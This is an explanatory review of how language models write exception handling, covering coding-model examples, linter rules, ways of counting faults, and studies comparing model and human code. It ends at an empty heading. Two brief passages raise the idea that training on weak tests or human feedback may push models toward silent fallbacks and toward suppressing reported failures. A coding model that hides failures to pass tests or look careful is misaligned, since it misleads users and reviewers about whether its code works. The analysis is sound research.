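# Exception handling in code written by language models

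## Exception handling and the ways it goes wrong

Exception handling is the part of a program that deals with failed operations, such as opening a missing file, making a network call that gets no answer, or reading a date in the wrong form. In most modern programming languages, a failing operation raises an exception, a signal that stops normal execution until some code, called a handler, catches it. Handlers begin with `except` in Python and `catch` in Java and C#. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that poor handling can crash systems and leak resources, and software researchers spent years counting the recurring mistakes in human code. Language models, the AI systems behind coding assistants, now write handlers too, so researchers count how often models leave handling out or add too much. They also study how models compare with human programmers and whether newer training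 methods have made these faults more common.

### One function, five versions

The following Python function opens a settings file, parses it as JSON (a plain-text format for structured data) and returns the number of seconds a program should wait for a network reply.

```python
import json

def load_timeout(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        settings = json.load(f)
    return settings["timeout"]
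```

Suppose a function `main` calls `start_client`, which calls `load_timeout("settings.json")`, and the file does not exist. The `open` call raises a `FileNotFoundError`. Python abandons the rest of `load_timeout` and looks for a `try` block around the failing line with an `except` clause for a matching type. It finds none, so the exception passes up to the line in `start_client` that made the call, and then to `main`. If any of these functions has a matching handler around the call, the handler runs and the program continues from there. Otherwise, the program stops and prints a traceback, which lists the calls that led to the failure and ends with the exception's type and message. According to the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions*, a clause matches the type it names and any type derived from it. `FileNotFoundError` is a kind of `OSError`, which is a kind of `Exception`, so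 a handler for any of the three would catch it.

Malformed JSON raises a `JSONDecodeError`, and a file without a timeout entry raises a `KeyError`. A typo such as `setings["timeout"]` in the last line raises a `NameError`, but only when that line runs, after the file has opened and parsed correctly, because Python doesn't look up a name until it reaches it.

To add handling, the programmer puts the three working lines inside a `try` block and follows them with a handler. A specific catch names the failure it expects and does something useful about it:

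```python
    except FileNotFoundError as err:
        raise SettingsError(f"No file at {path}; run setup first") from err
```

`SettingsError` stands for an exception type that the programmer has defined for this program, and `from err` keeps the original exception attached to the new one. A broad catch accepts nearly every kind of exception. This one records the failure in a log and then raises the same exception again:

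```python
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Could not load %s", path)
        raise
```

A bare catch names no exception type at all, and the word `pass` tells Python to do nothing:

```python
    except:
        pass
```

A silent fallback returns a default or substitute value after a failure without telling the caller:

```python
    except Exception:
        return 30
```

The fifth version is the original function, with no handling. The table shows what each one passes to its caller.

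| Version | File missing | File fine, `setings` misspelled |
|---|---|---|
| Specific catch | `SettingsError` with the path and a remedy | `NameError` pointing to `setings` |
| Broad catch, logs and re-raises | `FileNotFoundError`, plus a log entry | `NameError`, plus a log entry |
| Bare catch with `pass` | `None` | `None` |
| Silent fallback | 30 | 30 |
| No handling | `FileNotFoundError` with the path | `NameError` pointing to `setings` |

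Both the bare catch and the silent fallback produce a swallowed exception, which a handler catches without fixing the problem, reporting it to the caller or raising the exception again. The damage then appears elsewhere. A Python function that ends without returning a value returns `None`, and many Python network calls wait forever if the timeout is `None`, so the program may hang later for no visible reason. The fallback is even harder to notice. With the typing mistake in place, a user who sets the timeout to 5 gets 30, as does everyone else, and nothing in the program's output shows that the settings file has no effect.

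The typing mistake is an old teaching example. Zadka's *Idioms and Anti-Idioms in Python* misspells `open` under a bare catch that exits with "could not open file!", which leads the programmer to inspect a file that has nothing wrong with it. Ubuntu's *Handling exceptions* forbids catching `NameError` at all. In Python, a bare catch also intercepts the signals that end a program on purpose. *bare-except / W0702*, an entry in the documentation for the widely used code checker Pylint, warns that a bare catch makes a program harder to interrupt with Control-C.

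Returning a default value can be reasonable. For example, if the documentation specifies 30 seconds when no settings file exists, a handler can catch `FileNotFoundError`, return 30 and log that it did so. The fallback above is faulty because it reports nothing and also returns the default when the file is damaged or a variable name is misspelled.

### Too little handling and too much

Code can have too little error handling as well as too much. An error path is missing when the code neither checks for nor handles a foreseeable failure, and no useful error reaches the caller. By that definition, the version with no handling is sound when the file is missing, because the caller receives an exception that includes the path. But it is missing an error path for invalid values. If someone writes `"ten"` in the settings file where the program needs a number, `load_timeout` returns the text without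 raising an error, and the failure occurs later, in code that never touched the file.

Over-defensive handling, the opposite fault, adds checks and handlers for failures that cannot occur or that the surrounding code already covers. An example would be a line after the `open` call that tests whether `f` is `None`, since `open` either returns a file or raises an exception. Such code takes time to read, and a later programmer may see it as evidence that the impossible case happens.

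A choice between these two, which newcomers find odd, is to write no handler and let the exception propagate. Zadka illustrates it with a function that returns the first line of a file. His first version checks that the file exists and then opens it, which fails if something deletes the file in between. He replaces the check with a handler that prints a message and exits. That suits a short script but would be wrong in a long-running server, where one unreadable file should not end the whole process. His improved version has no handler, because only the caller knows whether to try another file, ask the user or give up. He then adds a `with` statement, as in `load_timeout`, so that the file closes whatever happens. The Python documentation similarly advises catching the types one intends to handle and letting unexpected ones propagate.

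This makes "too little" handling hard to count. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *From Misuse to Mastery*, gave ChatGPT 92 Java tasks and judged by hand that 81 of the resulting programs handled exceptions incompletely, while 5 abused `try` and `catch`. When they added "Please pay attention to potential exceptions" to the prompt, incomplete handling fell to 35 programs and abuse rose to 20. Some of the rise in abuse may come from the labelling, because each program received only one label and incompleteness took priority, which would hide abuse in any program that had both faults. Their standard of completeness is also strict. In their example, a program reads and writes an element of a Java list by position. The library already raises an exception when the position is out of range, but the version they present as best practice checks the position first and explicitly raises the same exception.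 A reviewer could classify that version as over-defensive.

### Where a broad catch belongs

Letting exceptions travel upward only works if something sensible waits at the top. At the outer edge of a program there is no caller left to make a better decision, and a broad catch is often correct there. A server that answers many requests might contain this loop:

```python
for request in incoming:
    try:
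        answer(request)
    except Exception:
        logging.exception("Request failed")
```

One malformed request should not stop the service for everyone else, and the programmer cannot list in advance every exception that `answer` might raise. The log keeps the full traceback, so a misspelled variable inside `answer` is still easy to find. Zadka also allows broad catches in a main function and in frameworks that run other people's code. Pylint's entry accepts even a bare catch in two cases: when the handler prints or logs the traceback, and when it does some cleanup and then re-raises the exception. *PEP 760*, a failed proposal to ban bare catches from Python, discusses an example of the second case from the mailing-list program Mailman, where the handler cancels an unfinished database transaction and re-raises. The proposal's supporters conceded that the handler was correct and asked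 only that programmers write `except BaseException:`, which does the same thing explicitly.

`except Exception:` is therefore right in the server loop but wrong in `load_timeout`, where the fallback is 30. Automatic rules that search for this line treat both cases the same.

### What researchers found in human code

de Pádua and Shang (2017), in *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns*, examined 16 well-known open-source projects, nine in Java and seven in C#, with nearly 11,800 catch blocks between them. They used static analysis, which means inspecting source code with rules and without running it. Their tool also worked out, from the code and its documentation, which exceptions each `try` block could raise. They searched for 19 anti-patterns. An anti-pattern in this sense is close to a code smell, a pattern that makes code harder to maintain or debug without necessarily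 making it wrong.

| Anti-pattern | What the handler does | Share of catch blocks, median project |
|---|---|---|
| Unhandled exceptions | misses some exceptions that could occur | 40.8% |
| Catch generic | catches a general type such as `Exception` | 31.9% |
| Unreachable handler | catches only exceptions that cannot occur | 28.0% |
| Over-catch | catches several more specific types under one | 24.6% |
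| Destructive wrapping | raises a new exception in place of the old | 22.3% |
| Catch and do nothing | is empty | about 9% |
| Catch and return null | returns an empty value | about 7% |

The last two medians are calculated from the percentages that de Pádua and Shang give for each project. They class empty handlers as rare because their threshold for "prevalent" is 20% in the median project. But the share of catch blocks that were empty ranged from 2.6% in one part of the data system Hadoop to 31.2% in Eclipse JDT Core, a set of Java development tools, so any comparison of AI-written code with human code depends heavily on whose code is used.

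The language matters as much. In the median C# project, roughly three quarters of catch blocks caught a general type, against 17.6% in the median Java project, and even the lowest C# project had a higher share than any Java project. De Pádua and Shang suggest this is because Java programs that ignore certain exceptions do not compile, a restriction C# does not have, and because Java editing tools propose the specific type to catch. There was no statistically significant difference between libraries and applications.

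These percentages don't measure how often code has bugs. The specific catch in `load_timeout` would probably count under both "unhandled exceptions", because it doesn't catch `JSONDecodeError`, and "destructive wrapping", because it raises a `SettingsError`. The figure for unreachable handlers depends on documentation, so a handler can look unreachable because the documentation omits that a library call may fail.

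*Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects* (de Pádua and Shang, 2018) examined whether the anti-patterns do harm. The study covered Umbraco, a C# system for managing websites, and two Java projects, Hadoop and Hibernate. For each source file that contained exception handling, de Pádua and Shang modelled the probability that users or developers would report a defect after release that the project later fixed. They started with a baseline model that used each file's size, complexity and change history, then added measures of 17 anti-patterns to see whether the model improved.

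Four of the 17 anti-patterns had a statistically significant link with defects in at least one project. Handlers that only log or display something were linked to defects in Umbraco and Hibernate, and general catches were linked to defects in Umbraco. The other two, ignoring a signal that interrupts a thread and logging an exception before raising it again, were linked to defects in Hadoop. Empty handlers were not among the four, though the procedure dropped closely correlated measures before fitting the models. Adding the anti-patterns raised the Umbraco model's fit from 0.09 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1, but raised it by only 0.02 in each Java project.

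The result for general catches looks like the strongest. A 10% increase over their average number raised the predicted probability of a defect by 10.5%, a larger effect than that of file size and complexity. But the number of general catches in a file was so closely correlated with the number and length of its catch blocks that the model treated them as one measure, so it can't separate the effect of breadth from that of quantity. Logging and re-raising, which the Python documentation calls the most common way to handle `Exception`, had an effect of only 0.3%. Hibernate files that wrapped more exceptions, by contrast, had fewer defects. De Pádua and Shang claim no causation, and one possible explanation is that files that access disks and networks need more handlers and also have more ways to fail.

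### How a coding model is made

Developers train a coding model in stages, and each could affect how it handles exceptions. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection that includes public source code, with its empty handlers and general catches. Then, in tuning on human preferences, people compare alternative answers and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people favour. Code that looks careful may win these comparisons whether or not its checks are needed. In reinforcement learning on tests, the model writes code and receives a reward when the code passes automatic tests. Suppose a test calls `load_timeout` on a missing file and checks only that it returns a number. The silent fallback passes and the version with no handling fails, so training on many such tests would favour the fallback. Training on tests that require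 a `FileNotFoundError` would have the opposite effect. Outsiders can rarely find out which kind of test dominates a model's training, so researchers have had to look for the effect in the code that models produce.

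## Choosing what to count and how to detect it

A researcher looking for exception-handling faults in model-written code has to decide which patterns count as faults, what to divide the count by, and whether to detect the faults with rules, a model or human reviewers. Each decision can change which of two collections of code appears to handle errors worse.

### What the common rules flag

The easiest way to count is with a linter, a static analysis program that prints a warning wherever code matches one of its rules. For Python, Pylint's `broad-exception-caught` (W0718) warns about `except Exception:`, and its `bare-except` warns about `except:` with no exception type.

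According to the source code of a Pylint version from before release 3.0, a handler gets the broad-catch warning if it catches `Exception` or `BaseException` (the default list, which a project can change) and its body has no top-level `raise` statement. A handler that re-raises only some exceptions, using a `raise` inside an `if`, still gets the warning. Any top-level `raise` silences it, even one that replaces the original exception with a vaguer one. The bare-except rule has the same exemption. The documentation also accepts a bare catch that logs the traceback, but Pylint still warns about it. Older versions call the broad-catch rule broad-except (W0703), so a script that searches Pylint's output for only the old or only the new name can wrongly report zero.

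Other tools flag different handlers. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, a rule in the Python linter Ruff, also flags `except Exception:` but exempts handlers that log the traceback or re-raise the exception. SonarSource's *Python static code analysis*, the rule catalogue for the code checker SonarQube, has a rule about `SystemExit`, the exception that ends a Python program on purpose. It flags a bare `except:`, `except BaseException` or `except SystemExit` that does not re-raise. It does not flag `except Exception`, because `SystemExit` is not a subclass of `Exception`. The table applies these three rules to the same handlers.

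| Python handler | Pylint, broad catch | Astral, BLE001 | SonarSource, `SystemExit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `except BaseException:` with `pass` | flagged | flagged | flagged |
| `except Exception:` returns 30 | flagged | flagged | not flagged |
| `except Exception:` logs the traceback and continues | flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
| `except Exception:` logs, then re-raises | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |
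| `except OSError:` returns `True` | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged |

The third row is the server loop, where a broad catch is correct. On a collection of server code, Pylint could therefore report many more faults than Ruff. The last row is a worse problem, because all three rules pass a handler that misleads its caller:

```python
def save_timeout(path, seconds):
    try:
        with open(path, "w") as f:
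            json.dump({"timeout": seconds}, f)
    except OSError:
        logging.warning("Could not save settings")
    return True
```

If the disk is full, the function logs a warning and returns `True`, so the caller continues as if the file had been saved. The handler names a specific exception type and isn't empty, and a linter can't detect that `True` means "saved". *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) presents 15 checks for code that fails quietly, 13 of them automated. One of the checks targets code that returns success after a critical operation has failed. Parris's example returns a status of "ok" from both the working path and the handler. Automating such a check requires guessing which return values signal success, and Parris cautions that not every pattern his scanner flags is a defect.

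### Java and JavaScript

Java methods can declare which exceptions they throw. SonarSource's *Java static code analysis* uses these declarations in a rule that flags `catch (Exception e)` only when no method in the `try` block explicitly throws `Exception`. It recommends listing the expected types instead, and adding `RuntimeException` if the programmer also means to catch runtime exceptions. `RuntimeException` is the parent of Java's null-pointer and out-of-range errors, so a handler can satisfy the rule and still catch most programming mistakes.

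The same catalogue has 28 Java rules tagged "error-handling". One requires programmers to either log an exception or rethrow it, but not both, although the Python documentation presents logging and re-raising as ordinary practice. Another flags debug features left on in production. A study that counted every warning with this tag would measure much more than bad handlers.

Classifying handlers as broad or narrow by the types they catch does not work in JavaScript, because a `catch` clause cannot name an exception type and so accepts whatever the code throws. A programmer who wants to handle one type has to test for it inside the handler and rethrow the rest. A JavaScript study therefore has to look at what the handler does.

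The simplest such test is whether the handler is empty. ESLint's *no-empty*, a rule in the standard JavaScript linter, flags empty blocks, including `if` and `while` blocks, so a researcher has to filter its output for `catch`. The rule ignores any block that contains a comment, even `// continue regardless of error`, so if a model writes more comments than people do, the rule will miss more of its swallowed exceptions. SonarQube may be stricter. In a post on SonarSource's forum, *javascript:S2486 should not be applied to unit tests*, a user complains that it warned about a `catch` containing only a comment. That handler was in a test, where the programmer had ignored the error deliberately, so researchers also need to decide whether to include test files in their sample.

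A JavaScript handler can also be present but useless. A promise is an object that represents a future result, and if the program doesn't wait for it, its failure arrives after the surrounding `try` block has finished. SonarSource has a separate rule for a `try` block that wraps such a promise, because the `catch` will never run. A researcher who counted handlers would count that code as handling errors.

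### The denominator

Suppose corpus A has 10 handlers per 1,000 lines of code, 30% of them broad, and corpus B has 4 handlers per 1,000 lines, 60% of them broad.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Handlers per 1,000 lines | 10 | 4 |
| Share of handlers that are broad | 30% | 60% |
| Broad handlers per 1,000 lines | 3 | 2.4 |

A has more broad handlers per line, but a larger share of B's handlers are broad. The two comparisons can differ because the rate per line is the number of handlers per line multiplied by the share that are broad. The rate per line describes how often a maintainer will run into a broad handler, while the share describes how the code catches exceptions when it does. If A came from a model and B from people, a study could make either look worse by reporting only one of these figures, so it should report both the number of handlers per line and the share that are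 broad.

Adding specific handlers that look harmless can lower the share of broad ones. Suppose the programmers of corpus B added six specific handlers per 1,000 lines for failures that cannot occur. Ignoring the few extra lines, B would then have 10 handlers per 1,000 lines, of which 2.4 are broad. Its share would drop from 60% to 24%, which counts as an improvement even though the code would have become over-defensive.

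The rate per line has a similar weakness with long-winded code. If a model takes twice as many lines as a person to do the same job and writes the same number of broad handlers, its rate is half as high. This is a realistic worry. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, cites a benchmark in which agents' code was 2.3 times more verbose than code in 473 open-source Python repositories. It also cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions, in which measures of complexity provided little information once the researchers controlled for size.

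Counting per file is easy but makes long files look worse, and a few files can dominate the average. Parris reports findings per file and counts every hit in a file separately. In his pilot comparison of AI-written and human code, one human-written TypeScript file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings among 100 files. The share of files with at least one finding would have been less sensitive to that file. De Pádua and Shang similarly reported the median project so that one large project could not determine the result.

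Counting faults per commit (one saved set of changes to a project) shows a reviewer how many faults to expect in each change, but it makes tools that produce large commits look worse. Dividing faults by the lines a commit adds would correct for this, although it brings back the problem with verbose code.

A warning's share of all issues depends on what else the linter reports. If a model produces 50 broad-catch warnings among 500 warnings, the share is 10%. A newer model that produces the same 50 but half as many other warnings would have a share of about 18% and look worse. The share also depends on which rules are counted. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu et al., 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, removed trivial rules such as missing newlines before counting style violations, which would raise the share of every remaining rule.

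Their benchmark also scores edits to existing code by subtracting the number of new violations from the number resolved and dividing by the original number, with a minimum of zero. An agent that fixes 6 of 9 violations and introduces 2 scores 4/9, or 0.44. The score is 0 if the project's tests fail after the edit. A score like this separates violations the agent added from those already in the file, which a simple count of the finished file can't do.

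Parris's headline figures use high-severity findings, but in his audit of six software systems, 11 of the 13 automated checks each gave all their findings the same severity. Selecting high-severity findings in that audit is therefore largely the same as selecting which checks to include.

### Rules, models and people as judges

Because a linter can't tell what a handler is for, researchers sometimes ask a language model to judge it. Parris gave a model, minimax-m2, the same checks as his rule-based scanner and compared their verdicts on code from one of the systems that had prompted his project. The scanner failed the code on 22 checks across three files. The model passed it on 17 of them: all 7 in `deliberation.py`, all 8 in `startup.py`, and 2 of 7 in `critic_infrastructure.py`.

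His larger scans are much less informative. On 1,124 files the scanner's rules produced 3,297 findings and the model none, but the prompts were too long, so the system cut off part of the code before it reached the model. The abstract gives a ratio of 44 scanner findings to each model finding, which matches one directory of 28 files, with 222 findings against 5. The three single files, where nothing was cut off, give 89 against 6, or about 15 to 1. Even this ratio is hard to interpret, because Parris asked the model to organise its output by check, while the scanner can report many hits for one check.

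Parris concludes that the model suppressed failures, and he suspects that training on human feedback teaches models to do this when writing and reviewing code. His comparison can't establish that, because it treats the rules' verdicts as the truth. No person judged which of the 22 verdicts, disputed or agreed, were right. A model that passed a broad catch that logs the exception at the top level of a server, for example, would be right and Pylint would be wrong. Parris also doesn't report whether the model failed any checks that the rules had passed. The comparison covers only one model and three files from the system that helped inspire the checks, so it shows that the model and the rules disagreed but gives little evidence about which to trust.

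Studies of related measurements give reason to doubt the accuracy of both language-model judges and static tools, though none of them measured exception handling. Kadam cites a study in which language models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python. In another study, every model judge's scores shifted after superficial edits such as renamed variables or added comments. Static tools gave inconsistent results on the same AI-written code, with one security scanner flagging 28% to 46% of programs and another 9.1% to 17%.

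The usual remedy is to have people label a random sample without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts. Precision is the share of flagged cases that people agree are faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the judge flagged. The sample must include handlers that the judge passed, because checking only flagged cases measures precision but not recall.

Raw agreement can be misleading. If people find 10 faulty handlers in a sample of 100, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but finds no faults. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance, so the judge that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. In Kadam's own review, a language model screened the papers and an engineer independently recoded a sample of 322. The model and the engineer agreed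 on 91.4% of the sample, which gave a kappa of 0.78.

Human reviewers also need clear instructions. Letting them apply several labels to one program avoids the problem with Ren and colleagues' single labels, which could hide a second fault.

### Detecting handling that isn't there

Missing handlers are harder to detect than bad ones because they leave no text for a rule to match. The omission may also be deliberate, as when `load_timeout` lets the exception for a missing file reach its caller. De Pádua and Shang's tool could find gaps in existing handling, but their percentages count only catch blocks, so they don't cover functions with no `try` block.

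Deciding that exception handling is missing requires a standard from outside the code, which is sometimes a specification. If the documentation specifies a 30-second timeout when no settings file exists, a test can delete the file and check the timeout. Without a specification, a researcher can compare the program with a reference solution, usually written by a person. The comparison shows which failures the reference handles, but a program with a different design may handle them elsewhere, and the reference may include unnecessary checks or lack necessary ones.

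Fuzzing runs a program on many random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. It would quickly find a settings file that makes `load_timeout` raise a `JSONDecodeError`, but someone must still decide whether that exception is a fault or a useful report to the caller. A fuzzer that detects only crashes would also miss the timeout of `"ten"`, which the function returns without raising an exception.

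Fault injection makes an operation fail on purpose and observes what the caller receives. This test replaces Python's `open` with a version that always reports a full disk:

```python
from unittest.mock import patch

with patch("builtins.open", side_effect=OSError("disk full")):
    try:
        caller_told = save_timeout("settings.json", 5) is not True
    except OSError:
        caller_told = True
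```

For the `save_timeout` function above, `caller_told` ends up `False`, so the test catches the false success that every linter rule missed. A version with no handler would pass the test, because the `OSError` would reach the caller. The drawback is that a researcher has to choose which operations to break and what counts as telling the caller, usually for each task.

Over-defensive handling is also hard to detect, because a rule would have to prove that a failure cannot occur or that other code already covers it. Linters find only simple cases, such as a handler that immediately re-raises the exception unchanged, which Pylint reports as useless. Parris's scanner works mostly one file at a time, so it can't reliably detect whether a caller in another file already handles the problem.

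Studies of code security had the same problem with counting. A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a model could score well by writing code that doesn't work. Kadam describes benchmarks that count a program as a success only if it passes its functional tests and resists attacks. A count of bad handlers needs a similar second check, since a program with no handlers has no broad, bare or empty ones. Running the program with injected faults, in addition to counting with a linter, would show whether a low count reflects careful handling or none.

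## Testing whether models leave error handling out

The most direct way to test whether a model omits error handling is to give it a task and look for missing checks and handlers in its code. Ren and colleagues did this by hand for ChatGPT's Java programs. Zhong and Wang argued in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* that code can run and still be unreliable. Their test, RobustAPI, gives models Java questions from the help site Stack Overflow and checks the answers for misuse of an API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. GPT-4 misused an API in 62% of its answers. Those misuses can include missing handlers, but also other mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order, so the figure doesn't measure how often GPT-4 left out error handling.

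Later experiments mostly compare the model's code with a solution that a person wrote for the same task.

### Java methods against human solutions

CoderEval is a benchmark whose tasks come with human-written reference solutions and tests. Researchers tested two sizes each of DeepSeekCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder on its Java tasks. All four models are small by current standards. They used greedy decoding, always picking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word).

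An automatic score compared each solution with the human-written reference and was negative when the solution was less robust. The researchers report that 35.2% of the models' solutions were less robust than the reference. To find out why, they took 437 low-scoring solutions and kept 400 after discarding those too wrong to compare. Two researchers then independently labelled the faults in each solution, using as many labels as needed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

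These numbers don't quite match. CoderEval has 230 Java tasks, so four models would produce 920 solutions, and 437 is 47.5% of them. The researchers changed their method between versions of the paper, and the 437 probably comes from an earlier one. The 35.2% figure is more recent, but the breakdown of faults seems to describe the larger set.

Around 90% of the faults were missing conditions of four kinds: checks for null (Java's marker for "no object"), for a specific value such as a length of zero, for a number outside its allowed range, and for a true-or-false setting. Missing null checks were the most common. Missing `try` and `catch` blocks, counted separately, were much rarer. The experiment therefore provides evidence mainly about input validation and little about exception handlers.

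The researchers also counted the conditions in each solution. A condition is a single true-or-false test, such as `child == null`. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Author of the code | Conditions per solution | Faults located at the first line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 1.37 | 75.0% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 1.45 | 70.0% |
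| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.97 | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.76 | 61.3% |
| Human reference | 2.03 | – |

All four models wrote fewer conditions than people did. The larger Qwen model wrote fewer than the smaller one, which came close to the human count. Counting conditions doesn't distinguish null checks from ordinary branches in the program's logic, so a model could match the human average and still omit the checks that matter.

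Across the models, 70% of the faults were at the first line of the method, where programmers usually validate their inputs. The counting rules explain part of this result. The researchers recorded only the earliest fault in each solution, and when a check was missing, they placed the fault where the reference had the check. A method that lacked one check at the top and two further down would count once, at the first line.

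They then recorded how the model ranked each possible next token at 250 places where a check was missing. In 63% of cases, `if` was among the top three. The researchers take this as a sign that the model implicitly recognises the need for a check. But `if` is a common way to begin a line of Java, and they don't report how it ranks in places that need no check. One variant of their repair method, RobGen, boosts `if` only where it already ranks in the top three, and this raised the smaller Qwen model from 1.97 conditions per solution to 5.40. This suggests that `if` also ranks highly in many places where the human programmer wrote no condition.

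Whether a missing null check is a fault depends on the task. One CoderEval task reads "Trim each element in the given string array and return the resulting array." and doesn't specify what to do if the array itself is null. A method that loops over a null array without checking it raises a `NullPointerException`, which travels up to the caller. By the definition used for `load_timeout`, this error path isn't missing, since the caller receives a useful error. A reference solution that checks for null and returns quietly behaves differently, but a model could not have learned that behavior from the description.

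### A C function and a negative number

The case for explicit checks is stronger in C, which has no exceptions. A C function that fails usually returns a special value, and if the caller doesn't check for it, the program continues with bad data. *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful* (Chong, Yao and Neamtiu, 2024) compared C code by GPT-4o with human code from popular public repositories. The tasks were 202 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles, and 18 data structures and algorithms, three of them cryptographic. For the data structures, the prompt contained only the header file or the function declarations from the human code.

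One task was a graph, a set of points joined by edges. The function `newGraph` creates a graph with `V` points. The human version begins like this:

```c
Graph newGraph(int V) {
    assert(V >= 0);
    Graph g = malloc(sizeof(GraphRep));
    assert(g != NULL);
```

GPT-4o's version, shortened to the lines that matter, has no checks:

```c
Graph newGraph(int V) {
    Graph g = malloc(sizeof(GraphRep));
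    g->edges = malloc(V * sizeof(int *));
```

`malloc` asks the system for a number of bytes and returns the null pointer, `NULL`, if it can't supply them. `assert` ends the program with an error message if its condition is false. Both versions work for any ordinary size, such as 10, but they behave differently when the size is −1.

In the human version, −1 fails the first `assert`, and the program stops with a message that shows the condition `V >= 0`. In GPT-4o's version, the multiplication converts −1 to an unsigned type, which has no negative values, so −1 becomes the type's largest value. On a 64-bit machine the program then requests about 18 quintillion bytes. `malloc` returns `NULL`, and the function stores it unchecked as the graph's list of edges. The program crashes later, when another function tries to read an edge, so the crash appears in that function instead of at the bad call.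 If the first `malloc` runs out of memory, GPT-4o's version crashes on the next line, whereas the human version stops at its second `assert`.

The human version is a debatable example of good error handling. A failed `assert` ends the process, which would be wrong in a server, and programmers can turn off all asserts when they compile. But an assert does report the failure where it happened. The comparison is also unusually clean, because Chong and colleagues found that GPT-4o reproduced the human code for this data structure except for the validation.

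The Clang static analyzer, a bug-finding tool for C, reported 128 security issues in GPT-4o's 220 files and 116 in the human ones. The whole gap comes from its warning for unsafe requests like the one in `newGraph`, which appeared 81 times for GPT-4o's code and 61 times for the human code. Without that warning, GPT-4o's code had 47 issues and the human code had 55. People also skip this check often, since this warning made up more than half of the issues reported in their code.

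GPT-4o's code had 10% more issues per file than the human code, but about 57% more per line, because its files were shorter. They averaged 103.5 lines against 192.1 for the data structures and algorithms, and 23.6 against 29.6 for the LeetCode problems. Some of the extra lines in the human code are the checks themselves, so leaving out a check raises GPT-4o's issues per line twice, by adding an issue and by shortening the file.

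### Recounting the crashes

Chong and colleagues also fuzzed 15 of the data structures and algorithms with a tool called AFL, which started from files of commands such as `insert 10` and mutated the values. They report that GPT-4o's code had 23.9% more unique crashes than human code, 451 against 364, and more hangs, 12 against 6. However, the human totals leave out the queue, the doubly linked list and the red-black tree, because bugs in the human versions prevented the researchers from fuzzing them. GPT-4o's crash total includes 117 from these three.

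| | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, published totals | 451 | 364 |
| Crashes, 12 programs fuzzed for both | 334 | 364 |
| Hangs, published totals | 12 | 6 |
| Hangs, 12 programs fuzzed for both | 11 | 6 |

On the 12 programs with results for both GPT-4o and human versions, the human code had more crashes. Only the difference in hangs remains, and it is based on very small numbers. The unit test results are consistent with this recount. The tests included edge cases such as removing an item from an empty queue, and all 15 of GPT-4o's programs passed while 3 of the human ones failed.

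Crash counts are a poor measure of missing checks because a failed `assert` ends the program with a signal that AFL records as a crash. Passing −1 to the human-written `newGraph`, for example, would add to the human code's crash count. For the graph program, AFL found 40 unique crashes in the human code and 25 in GPT-4o's, even though the human version has the checks. Chong and colleagues don't separate deliberate stops from memory errors, so the fuzzing results can't show whether the human or GPT-4o handled bad input better.

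The LeetCode half is biased in the other direction, because the human solutions had to pass the site's tests before they entered the repository, while GPT-4o's were first attempts. Of GPT-4o's 202 solutions, 25 failed. Twelve of these had runtime errors such as buffer overflows, and Clang had missed 8 of the 12.

### What 86,726 failures can reveal

Rare faults are hard to see in small samples, so Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied only programs that failed. They collected solutions that seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight gpt-oss:120b, wrote for 1,651 programming-contest problems in C++, Java, C and Rust. They kept the 86,726 solutions that did not compile or crashed during testing. The table breaks down the crashes in each language when the prompt gave only the problem.

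| Cause of the crash | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position outside an array or list | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Wrong assumption about input format | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
| Number too large for its type | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Null pointer | 2.6% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

The large differences between languages come partly from which mistakes each language reports as errors. In debug mode, Rust stops the program when a calculation exceeds the range of its type, while C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. If a model wrote the same unguarded multiplication in all four languages, the mistake would show up in the Rust results but rarely in the others. Similarly, the usual input functions in C and C++ skip blank lines and spaces, so a mistaken assumption about the input format tends to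 produce a wrong answer, which Nogueira and colleagues excluded. In Java and Rust, the same mistake is more likely to raise an error.

Nogueira and colleagues conclude that generated code often omits basic input checks and memory safeguards. They give examples but did not count missing checks, and their classification has no category for them. Its "Position outside an array" category includes both programs that did not check their input and programs whose algorithm was wrong. In one Java example, a loop reads the entry two places back in an array, and its first pass tries to read position −1. The loop needs correcting, because checking the user's input would not help.

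Selecting only failing code also limits the conclusion. Without the number of programs that worked, the shares can't show how often a model leaves a check out, and without human solutions to the same problems, they can't show whether people do it less. A model can also have a larger share of one kind of crash but fewer such crashes. Null pointers caused 12.1% of gpt-oss:120b's Java crashes (16 crashes) and 5.4% of Qwen2.5 14B's (50 crashes).

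The labels came from GPT-4.1-mini, which matched the agreed human label for 81% to 91% of sampled runtime errors, depending on the language. The two people who labelled the sample had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62 before they discussed their disagreements, so the causes were hard to identify even by hand. When a program reported only a segmentation fault, the standard message for an illegal memory access, the model tended to attribute the error to an array position, which may inflate the first row of the table.

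### Patches for existing projects

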